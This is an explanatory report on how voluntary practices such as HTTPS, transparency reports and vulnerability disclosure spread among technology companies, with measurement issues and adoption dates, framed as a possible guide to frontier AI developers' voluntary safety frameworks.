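# How voluntary security and transparency practices spread among technology companies, and what this suggests for AI safety

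## Which practices are meant, and when has a firm adopted one?

Since the mid-1990s, technology companies have adopted several security and transparency practices that no law required at first. Five have a record long enough to study: encrypted web connections (HTTPS), end-to-end encryption of messages, regular reports on government requests for user data, agreed rules for disclosing security flaws, and payments to outsiders who report such flaws. Some of these practices reached nearly every large company within a few years of the first adopter, while others spread only among certain kinds of firm.

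People who work on AI safety look to this record because frontier AI developers are in a similar position. These are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The earliest of these policies came out before any law required one. If outsiders can work out what made rivals copy one another on encryption, the same pressures might work for safety testing. New America's *Getting Internet Companies To Do The Right Thing*, a set of case studies by a Washington think tank, looks for the conditions that most often lead a company to protect its users when nothing compels it to. The studies cover encryption in transit, two-factor login and transparency reports, but not AI, so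 applying their lessons to AI needs a separate argument.

### The five practices

HTTPS is the encrypted and authenticated form of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Rideout (2008), in *Making security easier*, told users of Gmail, Google's email service, that someone sharing a café's wifi can read mail sent over plain HTTP but not over HTTPS. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, list two further protections: nobody along the route can alter the page, and the browser can confirm that it has reached the intended site. That confirmation depends on a certificate, which the site obtains from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the site's identity.

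HTTPS protects data only on its way to the company. The company receives everything in readable form, and anyone who breaks into its servers or obtains a court order may be able to read it too. End-to-end encryption prevents this by letting only the communicating users decrypt the content. A messaging company that uses it can't read the messages it carries, though it may still know who wrote to whom, and when. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, Celi and colleagues, 2023), an expired working draft that never became a formal standard, sets a strict test that a service fails if anyone can decrypt the content at any point between the two ends.

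A transparency report is a company's regular publication of figures on government requests for user data or content removal and, in later years, on the company's own content decisions. Its benefit is less tangible, because the report does not block any request. A person whose email provider hands messages to the police may never find out, and without published totals no outsider can tell whether the provider receives ten such requests a year or ten thousand. The report gives users and legislators a sense of that scale. It also gives the company something to show the public, which is why New America's *Case Study #3* compares the practice to corporate social responsibility programmes.

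In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Suppose a student discovers that an app-controlled door lock will open for anyone who changes one number in a message to it. If the student posts this online at once, burglars can learn of it before the maker can fix it. If the student tells only the maker, and the maker does nothing, owners will go on trusting a broken lock. Coordinated disclosure gives the maker time to fix the flaw while still letting owners eventually learn about it. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from CERT/CC, a centre that has brokered such disclosures since 1988, includes informing the public as part of the process, along with gathering reports and passing them to those who need them.

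Guidance for companies has become fairly specific. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners. It asks a company to publish a policy that covers which tests outsiders may run, how to submit a report and how long a fix should take. It also recommends a "safe harbor" clause, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Researchers have faced legal threats for this kind of work.

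A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. It gives the student with the door lock a reason to look for flaws and a lawful buyer for any that turn up. Many companies have a disclosure policy but no bounty. The US government requires its own agencies to publish disclosure policies, but CISA (2024) describes bounties as an "optional feature" of the platform it runs for them.

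### What "voluntary" covers

A practice counts as voluntary here if no law required it when it began, even if many people were pressing for it. New America calls the emergence of transparency reports "organic and voluntary" and in the same study credits campaigners, public ratings and rivalry between companies. Officials can also apply pressure without legislating. New America's *Key Lessons* describes US Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrating in a coffee shop how easily a stranger could take over someone's account on a site that lacked encryption.

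A voluntary practice can also become compulsory later, for some firms or for all. According to CISA, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires suppliers that operate in the Union to maintain a vulnerability disclosure policy. Felt and colleagues mention a White House memorandum that required federal websites to use HTTPS. Both practices began voluntarily, but a company that adopts one under such a rule is poor evidence about what makes companies act without a rule.

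Gatekeepers make it harder than legislators do to tell whether a practice is voluntary. A gatekeeper is a firm, such as a browser maker, whose product others depend on and which can penalise or refuse those who do not comply. For example, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, announced in October that Google's browser now asks all users by default for permission before it opens a site over plain HTTP. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) sets out a plan for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authority keys of one common type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027, as part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A site whose certificate depends on such a key must get a new one, or Chrome will show its visitors a full-page warning.

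A shop owner is legally free to ignore both changes, but few online shops seem likely to do so, and for them Google's rule is almost as binding as a statute. The browser maker chose its policy. The same practice can therefore be voluntary for one firm and nearly compulsory for the thousands that depend on it.

### Three dates for one adoption

When did Google adopt HTTPS for Gmail? The company's own announcements support several answers.

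Gmail supported HTTPS from its launch, but only for people who typed "https" into the address. For everyone else, it encrypted only the login page. In July 2008 Google added a setting to always use HTTPS but left it off by default. Rideout explained that encryption made mail slower and that people who did not regularly log in from cafés, airports or college dorms might not need it.

In June 2009 a group of researchers and academics wrote to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, asking the company to "make security and privacy the default" for Gmail, Docs and Calendar (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Google*, 2009). In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Open letter to Google* (2009), a post on a Cambridge security blog, one of them put the number of signatories at 38 and complained that Google had put the option where few people would find it, so practically everyone who read Gmail over public wifi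 was unprotected.

Google turned HTTPS on by default for all Gmail users on 12 January 2010, after months of studying the trade-off between security and speed (Schillace, 2010, *Default https access for Gmail*). Users who trusted their own network could still turn it off. Google removed that option in March 2014, when Lidzborski (2014), in *staying at forefront of email security*, announced that Gmail would always use HTTPS. By then Google was also encrypting every message as it moved between its own data centres, a part of the journey that the café example leaves out.

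"Adopted" can refer to when a firm first offers a practice as an option, when it makes the practice the default (on for every user unless they turn it off), or when it extends the practice to the whole product. For HTTPS in Gmail, the option date is launch day, or 2008 if an option must appear in a menu. The default date is 2010, and the whole-product date is 2014. The wiki page *Timeline of HTTPS adoption* describes the progression from available to opt-in to default as the general pattern among large sites.

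An option date shows that a firm has the technology, but a default date is a far better guide to how many people the technology protects, since most users never open the settings page. Google could encrypt a whole Gmail session by 2008, but it waited another year and a half to make this the default because of a judgement about cost. Accounts differ on what changed that judgement. New America's *Case Study #1* attributes the change to years of pressure from privacy advocates and to hacking from China, neither of which appears in Schillace's post.

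The scheme needs some adjustment to fit all the other practices. End-to-end encryption fits well, since several messaging apps offered it as an option long before, or instead of, making it the default. A transparency report has no user setting, so the closest equivalent to a whole-product date is when the report covers every country and every type of request. A bug bounty may start with one product and cover the rest later.

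The choice of date also affects which company counts as the first mover, meaning the first major firm to adopt a practice. New America names Google as the first mover in all three of its case studies, and for encryption it uses the date when encryption became the default. New America discloses that Google is one of its funders, but the claim can be checked against public announcements. In New America's account, a few companies then follow the first mover and people start to call the practice a best practice. It becomes standard once almost all the major companies have adopted it.

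A holdout is a firm that still lacks a practice after most comparable rivals have adopted it. A webmail service without default HTTPS in 2009 was not a holdout, because its rivals did not have it either. Which firms count as holdouts can depend on which rivals are judged comparable. A company that sells advertising based on the content of messages, for example, gives up more by encrypting them than a company that sells phones, so grouping the two together is a matter of judgement.

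### Counting firms, counting users, judging the work

Even with the date fixed, a practice's spread can mean its breadth, which is how many firms have adopted it, or its coverage, which is how many users, or how much of their activity, it protects. These can differ widely, as when WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption and a single company's decision extended coverage to more than a billion people.

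Felt and colleagues, a team from Google, Mozilla and Cisco, found the same divergence when they measured how much of the web used HTTPS in February 2017. Their figures are now out of date, but the spread among them is still the best illustration of the problem.

| Measure, February 2017 | Share with HTTPS |
| --- | --- |
| Sites offering HTTPS, from a list of about a million | 40% |
| Sites using it by default, same list | 10% |
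| Sites using it by default, 100 popular sites outside Google | 44% |
| Pages loaded in Chrome on Windows, United States | 63% |
| Browsing time in Chrome on Windows, United States | 76% |

Someone could cite 10% to show that the web had barely begun to encrypt, or 76% to show that the job was nearly done, and both figures would be correct. They differ because people spend most of their time on a small number of very large sites, which had adopted encryption early. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern a year later, when most page visits were protected by HTTPS but only a minority of sites supported it.

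Small choices in how adoption is measured can change the result considerably. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who each run a Google search and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens every result in a new tab, and 10% of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other returns to the search page with the back button, reloading the encrypted page each time, and 50% of that person's page loads are encrypted. Felt and colleagues also scanned the world's 100 most popular sites, twenty of which belonged to Google, the first mover. All twenty counted as offering HTTPS but not as using it by default, because of a brief unencrypted redirect from google.com to www.google.com.

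Quality, meaning how well a firm carries out the practice, is harder to measure than breadth or coverage. New America found that companies publishing transparency reports counted requests and defined terms so differently that nobody could reliably compare or combine their figures. A company with a vague report still counts as an adopter. Similarly, a site that redirects visitors to HTTPS, the encrypted version, can still leave the first moment of each visit open to attack. An instruction called HSTS closes most of that gap by telling the browser to use HTTPS from then on, but only 3% of the million sites sent it in 2017.

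A firm with a disclosure programme can still deliberately hide flaws from its customers. CISA warns companies against silent fixes, in which the maker repairs a flaw without disclosing it, so customers have little reason to update quickly. It also warns against blanket non-disclosure agreements, and advises companies to check whether the terms of any outside bounty service include them. A firm that pays for reports on condition of permanent silence has a bug bounty but not coordinated disclosure, and its customers may never learn about the flaws reported.

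The definition of end-to-end encryption is itself disputed. Some proposed systems leave the encryption mathematically intact but scan each message for prohibited material on the user's phone before sending it. Knodel and colleagues argue that this violates what users expect of end-to-end encryption, whatever the reason for the scan. A company that built such a system could still advertise end-to-end encryption, so a count of adopters based on advertisements would include it.

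## How did encrypted web connections become the default?

Netscape, one of the first browser companies, developed a way to encrypt web connections in 1994. For the next fifteen years, most sites that used it encrypted only the pages where people typed a password or card number. Large companies began to encrypt everything after 2010, under criticism from security researchers and after several revelations about hacking and surveillance. Most small sites followed later, once certificates were free and browser makers had started to penalise plain HTTP.

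### Why sites encrypted only logins and payments

Google said it left Gmail's encryption off by default for the sake of speed. In *The Market's Law of Privacy*, a law review article on how privacy technologies spread, Gupta (2017) notes that setting up encrypted connections also uses bandwidth and processor time, which can add up on a large site. Better technology gradually reduced this overhead, and by 2019 Aas, Barnes and colleagues described it in *Let's Encrypt* as negligible in typical applications.

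For a small site, the certificate was a bigger obstacle. In mid-2015 the five largest paid certificate authorities charged $69 to $399 a year, with an average of $178, to cover a single domain name. A certificate that also covered every subdomain averaged $766. One company, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to revoke them.

Besides paying for a certificate, the owner of a bakery's website, say, had to generate a cryptographic key, send the authority a signing request, prove control of the domain by hand, wait (sometimes for days) and then edit the server's configuration. Installing the certificate often took administrators more than an hour, and they had to repeat the job every year or so. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were configured correctly, and about 13% were configured so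 poorly that some visitors could not reach the site.

Sites that loaded material from other sites also depended on those sites to adopt HTTPS. Browsers treat a page as fully secure only if everything on it arrives over HTTPS, so if a newspaper encrypted its own articles but loaded adverts or pictures from a partner over HTTP, its readers would see a warning until the partner switched too.

Companies also faced little competitive pressure, because their rivals did not encrypt either. Alma Whitten, a Google security engineer, replied to the researchers' open letter of June 2009 that free, always-on HTTPS was "pretty unusual in the email business" (Silicon Republic, *Gmail goes HTTPS by default*, 2010). Goldman's *Google's E-Mail, Cloud Security Criticized* (2009) reports that the researchers considered several other companies equally at fault, but wrote to Google because they thought it could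 set the standard for the rest.

### What changed the large companies' minds

On 12 January 2010, the day Google announced Gmail's new default, it also disclosed a serious break-in. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the company had detected an attack from China in mid-December. The attackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and targeted at least twenty other large companies. They also seemed to want access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but they got into only two accounts and saw only subject lines and account details such as the creation date. Google's investigation also found that, separately from this attack, outsiders had routinely accessed the accounts of dozens of people who campaigned for human rights in China, most likely through phishing or malware.

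The Chinese attacks may have hurried Google's decision to turn on HTTPS, but the researchers' complaint about public wifi seems to explain it better. New America concludes that the attacks prompted the decision, and the shared date gives that some support. But HTTPS protects messages from being intercepted on the way, so it would not have stopped the attackers Drummond described, who had broken into Google's own systems or the users' computers. The months of study that Schillace mentioned also probably began before mid-December.

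That complaint became much harder to ignore in 2010 with the release of Firesheep, a hacking tool. When someone logs in, a site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with every later request to identify the user. On sites that encrypted only the login page, the browser sent this cookie unencrypted. A person running Firesheep in a café could copy other customers' cookies and enter their social network accounts without learning their passwords. Encrypting the whole session prevents this. Firesheep was the tool that Senator Schumer demonstrated in a coffee shop.

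In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was intercepting the traffic of major internet companies, in part by tapping the private links between their data centres. HTTPS does not protect messages on these links, since a company may copy a message in readable form to another data centre after receiving it. Companies responded to the leaks by encrypting these links as well as their connections to users. New America attributes this to concern about their security and their reputation with customers abroad.

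It is unclear how much Snowden's disclosures contributed to the spread of encryption. New America writes that the loss of confidence abroad forced all of Google's competitors to follow its lead, but also reports that other email and search providers began adopting encryption soon after Gmail did. Felt and colleagues cite scans of about a million sites in which the number with certificates rose by 23% between 2012 and 2013.

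New America also reports that HTTPS went from 13% of web traffic in 2014 to over half by the end of 2016, but the two figures probably measure different things. A study of one home internet provider in 2014 found that HTTPS carried 13.8% of downloaded data but 44.3% of connections, so the starting figure looks like a share of data and the final one like a share of pages. On a single Japanese network link that researchers measured the same way throughout, HTTPS rose from around 20% to around 40% of web traffic between January 2014 and January 2017. This slower but still rapid growth fits the view that Snowden sped up a change already under way.

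### How Let's Encrypt made certificates free

None of this helped the bakery, which had no foreign customers to reassure and still had to pay for a certificate and do the paperwork. Two groups had been working on that problem since 2012. One was at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the other was at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They began working together in May 2013, just before newspapers started publishing Snowden's documents, and founded a nonprofit to run an automated certificate authority called Let's Encrypt. It opened to the public on 3 December 2015.

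Suppose the bakery wants a certificate for its domain. Software on its server now handles the whole exchange:

1. The software registers with Let's Encrypt and asks for a certificate for the domain.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random string of characters.
3. The software places that string in a file at an agreed address on the bakery's site.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the string matches, whoever made the request must be able to control what appears on the site.
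5. The software sends a signing request, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.

The certificate lasts 90 days, which is short enough to discourage people from renewing by hand, and the software orders a new one before it runs out. The check does not establish whether the site's owner is honest. A fraudster who registers a misspelling of a bank's name controls that domain and can get a certificate for it.

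Automation allows Let's Encrypt to offer certificates for free. Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates* quotes the organisation's figures for early 2020, when it served nearly 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million. That works out at less than two cents per site per year.

A new authority also needs browsers to trust it, and additions to their lists of trusted authorities can take years to reach most phones. Let's Encrypt avoided the wait by getting an established authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for its certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the start. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a rival scheme published in 2012 that required browsers and websites to change together. Neither had a reason to go first, and by 2019 no major browser supported DANE and almost no sites used it.

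Many site owners got HTTPS without choosing it. By 2019 around 200 hosting companies, which run websites for customers, had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some switched on encryption for every customer automatically. One hosting group, Unified Layer, accounted for nearly 34 million, or 27%, of the sites with Let's Encrypt certificates.

Let's Encrypt increased the number of encrypted sites much more than the share of browsing that encryption protected. In January 2019, it supplied certificates to 35% of the HTTPS sites among the top million but only 5% of those among the top thousand. Its certificates secured less than 4% of the connections made by users of Firefox's test version.

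Other certificate authorities also gained from the growth of HTTPS. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to January 2019. The number without HTTPS fell by almost 42,000, from 62,142 to 20,362. Only 30,229 of the whole group were using Let's Encrypt at the end, so more than a quarter of the newly encrypted sites must have got their certificates elsewhere.

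### From a search ranking to a permission prompt

Google had started pushing other sites towards HTTPS before Let's Encrypt opened. On 6 August 2014 it announced that its search engine would rank encrypted sites slightly higher. Google called this "a very lightweight signal", but a shop that gets most of its customers through search has reason to care about even a small drop in the rankings. Google also began publishing a list showing which of the most visited non-Google sites used HTTPS.

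Gupta argues that these steps, together with Chrome's 59% share of the browser market, show that a single dominant firm drove adoption. On Windows, the share of pages that Chrome loaded over HTTPS did rise, from 39% in March 2015 to 52% in January 2017. But these figures begin seven months after the ranking change, so they can't show whether it sped up growth. Let's Encrypt also opened partway through the period and may account for some of the increase.

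Browser warnings came next, and Chrome made them harder to ignore in stages.

| Date | What Chrome did about plain HTTP |
| --- | --- |
| January 2017 | Labelled pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers |
| 2018 | Extended the label to all HTTP pages |
| 2022 | Offered a setting that asks permission before opening an HTTP site |
| April 2026 | Turned this on for over a billion users who had chosen stronger protection |
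| October 2026 | Turned it on for everyone, for public sites |

Firefox introduced a similar password warning in January 2017. Browser makers also reserved more and more new features for HTTPS sites, so developers had to encrypt their sites to use those features.

DeBlasio and colleagues explain why Google decided the label was not enough. People often miss it. Some HTTP addresses redirect to an encrypted page so quickly that the browser has no time to show the label. It also appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have read or altered the data. The new prompt appears before the connection, while the user can still turn back.

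Users can also click through the prompt or switch the setting off. Chrome asks about a site again only if the user has not visited it for at least two weeks. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early figures from Google showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. According to Google, no other browser had yet made such a prompt the default for all users.

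### What the browsers counted

The best evidence of how much web browsing is protected by HTTPS comes from browsers. In the system that Felt and colleagues used, the browser counts HTTP and HTTPS pages as they finish loading, keeps the tally on the user's device and sends back only the totals. The table combines Google's figures with those that Let's Encrypt published from Firefox data.

| Date | Firefox page loads over HTTPS | Chrome page loads over HTTPS |
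| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 39.5% (December) | 30–45% |
| June 2016 | 45% | |
| January 2017 | 50% (two-week average) | 52% on Windows, 45% on Android |
| June 2017 | 58% | |
| Around 2020 | 81% (February) | 95–99% |

Aas, who runs Let's Encrypt, points out in *Milestone* that the web took 20 years to reach 40% encryption and then gained another 18 percentage points in the 19 months after the service opened. But Aas told the security news site Threatpost that Let's Encrypt could not take all the credit.

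By 2020, Chrome's HTTPS share was at least 14 points higher than Firefox's. Aas and Gran (2020), in *Let's Encrypt Has Issued a Billion Certificates*, put Firefox's worldwide share at 81%, while Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, put Chrome's at 95–99%. The figures differ partly because the browsers count different things. When Felt and colleagues compared them in 2017, Chrome counted pages saved from an earlier visit, while Firefox mostly ignored them. Repeatedly returning to a saved page of Google results would therefore raise Chrome's HTTPS share but not Firefox's. Firefox also counted PDFs and similar files, which Chrome left out.

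The two groups of users also differed, since Chrome collected data unless people opted out, while Firefox collected it only from the 0.7% who opted in.

These differences already existed in January 2017, when the two browsers' figures were close, so they probably don't explain the whole gap. Google's "around 2020" is also imprecise. Aas and colleagues gave Chrome's range as 72–95% in 2019, and Thompson and colleagues put Linux at only 84% as late as 2025. Chrome's true figure for February 2020 may have been much closer to Firefox's.

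HTTPS use also varied widely between countries. In February 2017, Chrome users on Windows loaded only 36% of pages over HTTPS in Japan and 29% in South Korea, compared with 63% in the United States. Felt and colleagues found India slightly ahead of Germany, although they had expected poorer countries to lag. They could not explain the low figures in Japan and South Korea, where many popular sites offered HTTPS.

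### Who still uses plain HTTP

The share of encrypted connections in Chrome largely stopped rising after 2020. Thompson and colleagues found that by far the largest part of the remaining unencrypted traffic came from private sites, such as a home router's settings page or a company's internal pages. Leaving these out raises the encrypted share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, from 95% to 98% on Windows, and to more than 99% on Android and Mac.

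Most private sites are poor examples of holdouts, because they cannot easily get a certificate. Millions of home routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so a certificate authority has no single owner to check. An attacker would also have to be on the local network to interfere with the connection. Chrome's new default therefore exempts private sites.

The remaining public sites have weaker reasons for using HTTP. Many use it only to redirect visitors instantly to an encrypted page. Visitors never see the redirect, but an attacker can still hijack it. Other sites help people set up devices at home, and until recently browsers blocked HTTPS pages from contacting such devices over HTTP. Chrome has now added a permission that allows it.

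### How much of this was voluntary?

Until January 2017, a site that stayed on plain HTTP risked a slightly lower ranking in Google's results and lost access to some browser features, but browsers did not warn its visitors. Adoption up to then is the best guide to what companies do without a serious penalty. Over roughly the year to February 2017, which included only the first weeks of warnings, the share of popular sites outside Google that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44%. Among the million sites that Felt and colleagues scanned, it rose only from 5% to 10%. Nearly half of large companies had therefore switched without much coercion, but most small sites had not.

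The penalties were only part of the reason for what followed, because the sites that switched early made it practical for Google to put pressure on the rest. Google tightened its rules only as adoption grew, and Thompson and colleagues write that widespread HTTPS made the permission prompt possible. If Chrome had interrupted people on half of all pages in 2017, many would have learned to click through without reading, or changed browser.

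Free certificates also made that pressure easier to accept. Warning customers away from the bakery's site would have been much harsher when the fix took $178 a year and an afternoon's work. The history of Let's Encrypt suggests that cost affects adoption, at least among small sites, since so few of them encrypted by default while certificates were expensive and awkward to install. This differs from Gupta's conclusion that once a major firm makes a standard dominant, the cost to everyone else appears not to affect its spread.

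A few public sites did not switch to HTTPS even when it was free. Before the October 2026 change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most remaining HTTP traffic. Thompson and colleagues write that the switch was not especially difficult for many of these companies, which had simply never given it attention.

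## How did transparency reports spread, and what happened to them?

In April 2010 Google became the first internet company to publish regular figures on the demands it received from governments. About ten companies were publishing such figures by June 2013, when newspapers began to report on Edward Snowden's leaked documents. A year later, about thirty were. Most large American internet and phone companies still report, but some now do so less often, and Twitter, since renamed X, went two years without a report.

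### What Google wanted and why rivals waited

Google's first report, the "Government Requests tool", showed how often authorities in each country had asked it to hand over user data or remove content in the second half of 2009. According to Dark Reading's *Google Tool Reveals Government Hunger For Data*, Brazil made the most requests for data (3,663), followed by the United States (3,560).

Google (2010) said it believed greater transparency would lead to less censorship, and hoped other companies would follow its example. New America traces Google's report partly to the company's troubles in China and partly to its wish to reform the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the US law on when police can demand data from online services. Few figures on such demands were public, so publishing totals would help anyone trying to persuade Congress to change the law. A director at the American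 Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted the reform to make these reports mandatory, so that other companies would "fall in line with Google" (ACLU of Northern California, *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments*).

Few companies published transparency reports without a law requiring them. The ACLU recalled in 2013 that Google's rivals had been afraid to draw attention to themselves. *The Transparency Reporting Toolkit* (Woolery, Budish and Bankston, 2016) found that many companies feared a report would attract more government requests. Reports also took staff time, especially at companies that had no total count of requests because they had tracked them in a shared email inbox or left them to local offices. At almost every company consulted for the toolkit, one committed employee had argued for the first report. According to New America, former Google employees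 at Twitter wanted to build on what Google had done.

Smaller companies could also doubt that transparency reports would benefit them. The president of PalTalk, a video chat service, said in June 2013 that Facebook and Google had to speak up because they had a billion users whose trust they could lose. He was not sure that PalTalk would gain anything from sharing such data.

### The rush after June 2013

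The date below for Google is the date of its own announcement. The other dates come from the ACLU of Northern California's *Where Are They Now?* (2013) and the *Transparency Reporting Index* (2025), a list of companies that have published reports, compiled by the digital rights group Access Now.

| First figures published | Company |
| --- | --- |
| April 2010 | Google |
| July 2012 | Twitter |
| March 2013 | Microsoft |
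| June 2013 | Facebook, Yahoo, Apple |
| January 2014 | Verizon |
| By April 2014 | Comcast, AT&T |
| 2015 | Amazon |

Facebook published its first figures on US government requests on 14 June 2013, about a week after the first Snowden stories, and Yahoo and Apple followed three days later. These disclosures were limited. Facebook reported only that it had received 9,000 to 10,000 requests over six months, covering 18,000 to 19,000 accounts, and did not break them down by type.

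Even so, the figures were useful to Facebook. Its general counsel called the press coverage of government access "sensationalist and inaccurate" and pointed out that the requests concerned a small fraction of one percent of accounts (Stretch, 2014, *Facebook Releases New Data About National Security Requests*). Before the leaks, a report risked drawing attention to a subject few customers thought about, but once customers feared mass surveillance, low figures could reassure them.

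The size of the jump depends on which companies one counts. When Facebook announced that it would report, the ACLU named eight companies that already did, and Access Now's index adds Leaseweb and Wickr, for a total of ten. By the end of June 2014 the index lists 28 companies, and including four that it omits or dates too late brings the total to about 32. That is a threefold rise, much less than the "order-of-magnitude increase" New America describes. *History of Transparency Reports*, published by TSPA, an association of content moderation professionals, puts the growth at 367%. The index's dates, taken at face value, give the same figure, with a rise from six companies before June 2013 to 28 a year later.

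The latest version lists 86 companies, but it includes any company that has ever published a report, and about a dozen have no figures listed for any year after 2022.

### What companies could not publish

US law let companies publish exact figures for ordinary police requests but not for national-security demands, which usually come with an order not to disclose them. These demands are either national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval, or orders from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

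In the summer of 2013, the US government offered companies two ways to report. They could publish a single total for police and national-security requests, in bands of 1,000. Or they could publish exact police figures and report national security letters in bands of 1,000, but they could not report FISA orders. Facebook chose the combined total. Google already published police requests and national security letters separately, and objected that merging them would be "a step back for users".

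Google and Microsoft asked the FISA court that June for permission to publish more, and Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn later filed similar requests. The five companies settled in January 2014. The Department of Justice (2014) let them publish either separate figures for national security letters and FISA orders, in bands of 1,000, or one combined national-security figure in bands of 250. They had to wait six months to publish the FISA figures and two years to include the first order served on a new product.

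Twitter was not part of the settlement. It sent the government a draft report in April 2014, and officials replied five months later that the draft contained classified information because it did not follow the January rules. Twitter sued for the right to publish the report.

Congress wrote revised bands into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Companies could now report letters and FISA orders separately in bands of 500. They could also publish one combined yearly figure in bands of 100, after waiting a year. Woolery and colleagues surveyed 41 companies in June 2016 and found none using bands of 100. Eight, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, used bands of 500, and eleven used bands of 250. Fourteen reported that they had received no national-security demands, which a company may say if it is true.

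Suppose a webmail company receives three national security letters in the first half of a year and 480 in the second. If it reports in bands of 500, it publishes "0–499" both times, and readers can't see the increase. If it receives 500 letters in the next half-year, it publishes "500–999", and a rise of 20 looks much larger than it is. The rules have barely loosened since. Apple still used bands of 500 and a six-month delay for its FISA figures in its report on the second half of 2025.

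### How much the reports tell anyone

Exact figures can mislead too. In the same Apple report, German authorities made about seven times as many requests about devices as those in mainland China (8,904 against 1,260), but the Chinese requests covered nearly 19 times as many devices (422,030 against 22,420).

At first, each company decided for itself how to count legal demands. If police ask about five email addresses that belong to one person, a company may count five identifiers or one account. If a single order demands both stored records and live monitoring, the company may count one request or two. Woolery and colleagues, who worked at New America and Harvard, published a template in December 2016 to make the reports comparable. Under the template, companies report every six months exactly how many legal demands of each type they received and how many they rejected. Above all, Woolery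 and colleagues urged companies to explain what they were counting.

In line with the template, Apple currently counts a combined order once and treats an amended request as a new one. But Apple assigns each request to the period in which it arrived, while companies following the template assign it to the period in which they acted on it. Because of such differences, figures from two careful companies may still not be comparable nine years after the template came out.

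Some telecoms companies were vague even when no law required it. *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) assessed reports from 13 telecoms companies in Canada, Britain and the United States. Only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica met all its criteria for detailed figures. Shaw and Videotron, two Canadian companies, reported in bands of 0–100, citing optional government guidelines. Ballard and Parsons called this an illusion of transparency, since readers could not tell whether either company had received any requests. Bell Canada, a much larger rival, published no report at all.

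Transparency reports did not stop the growth in US requests to Google for user data, which rose from 3,560 in the second half of 2009 to 8,438 in the second half of 2012. The reports may still have restrained governments, because Google's services were also growing and nobody knows how many requests there would have been without the reports.

*The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (Parsons, 2017) concluded that telecoms companies' reports had changed corporate behaviour somewhat but had done little to make governments more accountable. It also found that Canadian companies routinely left out how they helped with surveillance when they were not legally required to help. A company can therefore publish an accurate count of legal demands and still leave out the part of its conduct it controls most.

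There is some evidence that transparency reports have practical benefits. *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross, 2026) summarises a private discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, a body where companies and campaigners work together on privacy and free expression. It reports that Bolo Bhi, a Pakistani group, uses transparency reports in lawsuits over the misuse of government powers, and that one company changed how it collects and keeps user data, partly because of increasingly broad government demands. Companies also need a reliable system for tracking requests before they can publish totals, and several told Woolery and colleagues that preparing a first report had made their handling of requests more consistent. These examples come from people who favour transparency reports, but they suggest that a report can be useful even if few members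 of the public read it.

### From government demands to companies' own rules

The early reports left out most of what platforms removed on their own initiative. A report might include a government's request that Twitter take down a post, but not the deletion of the same post by Twitter's moderators under the company's rules. Etsy, an online marketplace, published the first figures on enforcement of its own policies in July 2015. Twitter added some in February 2016. In 2018 a coalition of campaigners and academics issued the Santa Clara Principles, which urged all platforms to report on moderation.

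Legislators were much quicker to require reports on content moderation than reports on government demands. A 2017 German law required large social networks to report twice a year on how they handled complaints about illegal content. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 then imposed reporting duties across the bloc, with the strictest on the largest platforms. India, Japan and Britain also have reporting requirements. Ross notes that laws less commonly require reports on government demands. Governments may find it easier to demand figures on companies' decisions than on their own surveillance.

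The European act does cover some of these demands. To comply with it, Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, includes figures on disclosure requests from EU countries in its voluntary report. But the act does not require a company to reveal how often police in Texas or Turkey ask for its users' messages.

### Retreats since 2022, and the effect of legal duties

Reporting had begun to falter well before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. In Nextgov's *Tech Companies Are Quietly Phasing Out a Major Privacy Safeguard* (2019), the founder of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit online library, said it had fallen behind on its reports for lack of time. How common this was is unclear, because Access Now's *Going dark* (2019) contradicts itself. It says that only 12 of 70 companies had published a report every year since their first, but also that only about 16% had failed to do so. Access Now's later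 index shows that most companies reported without gaps, which fits the 16% figure better.

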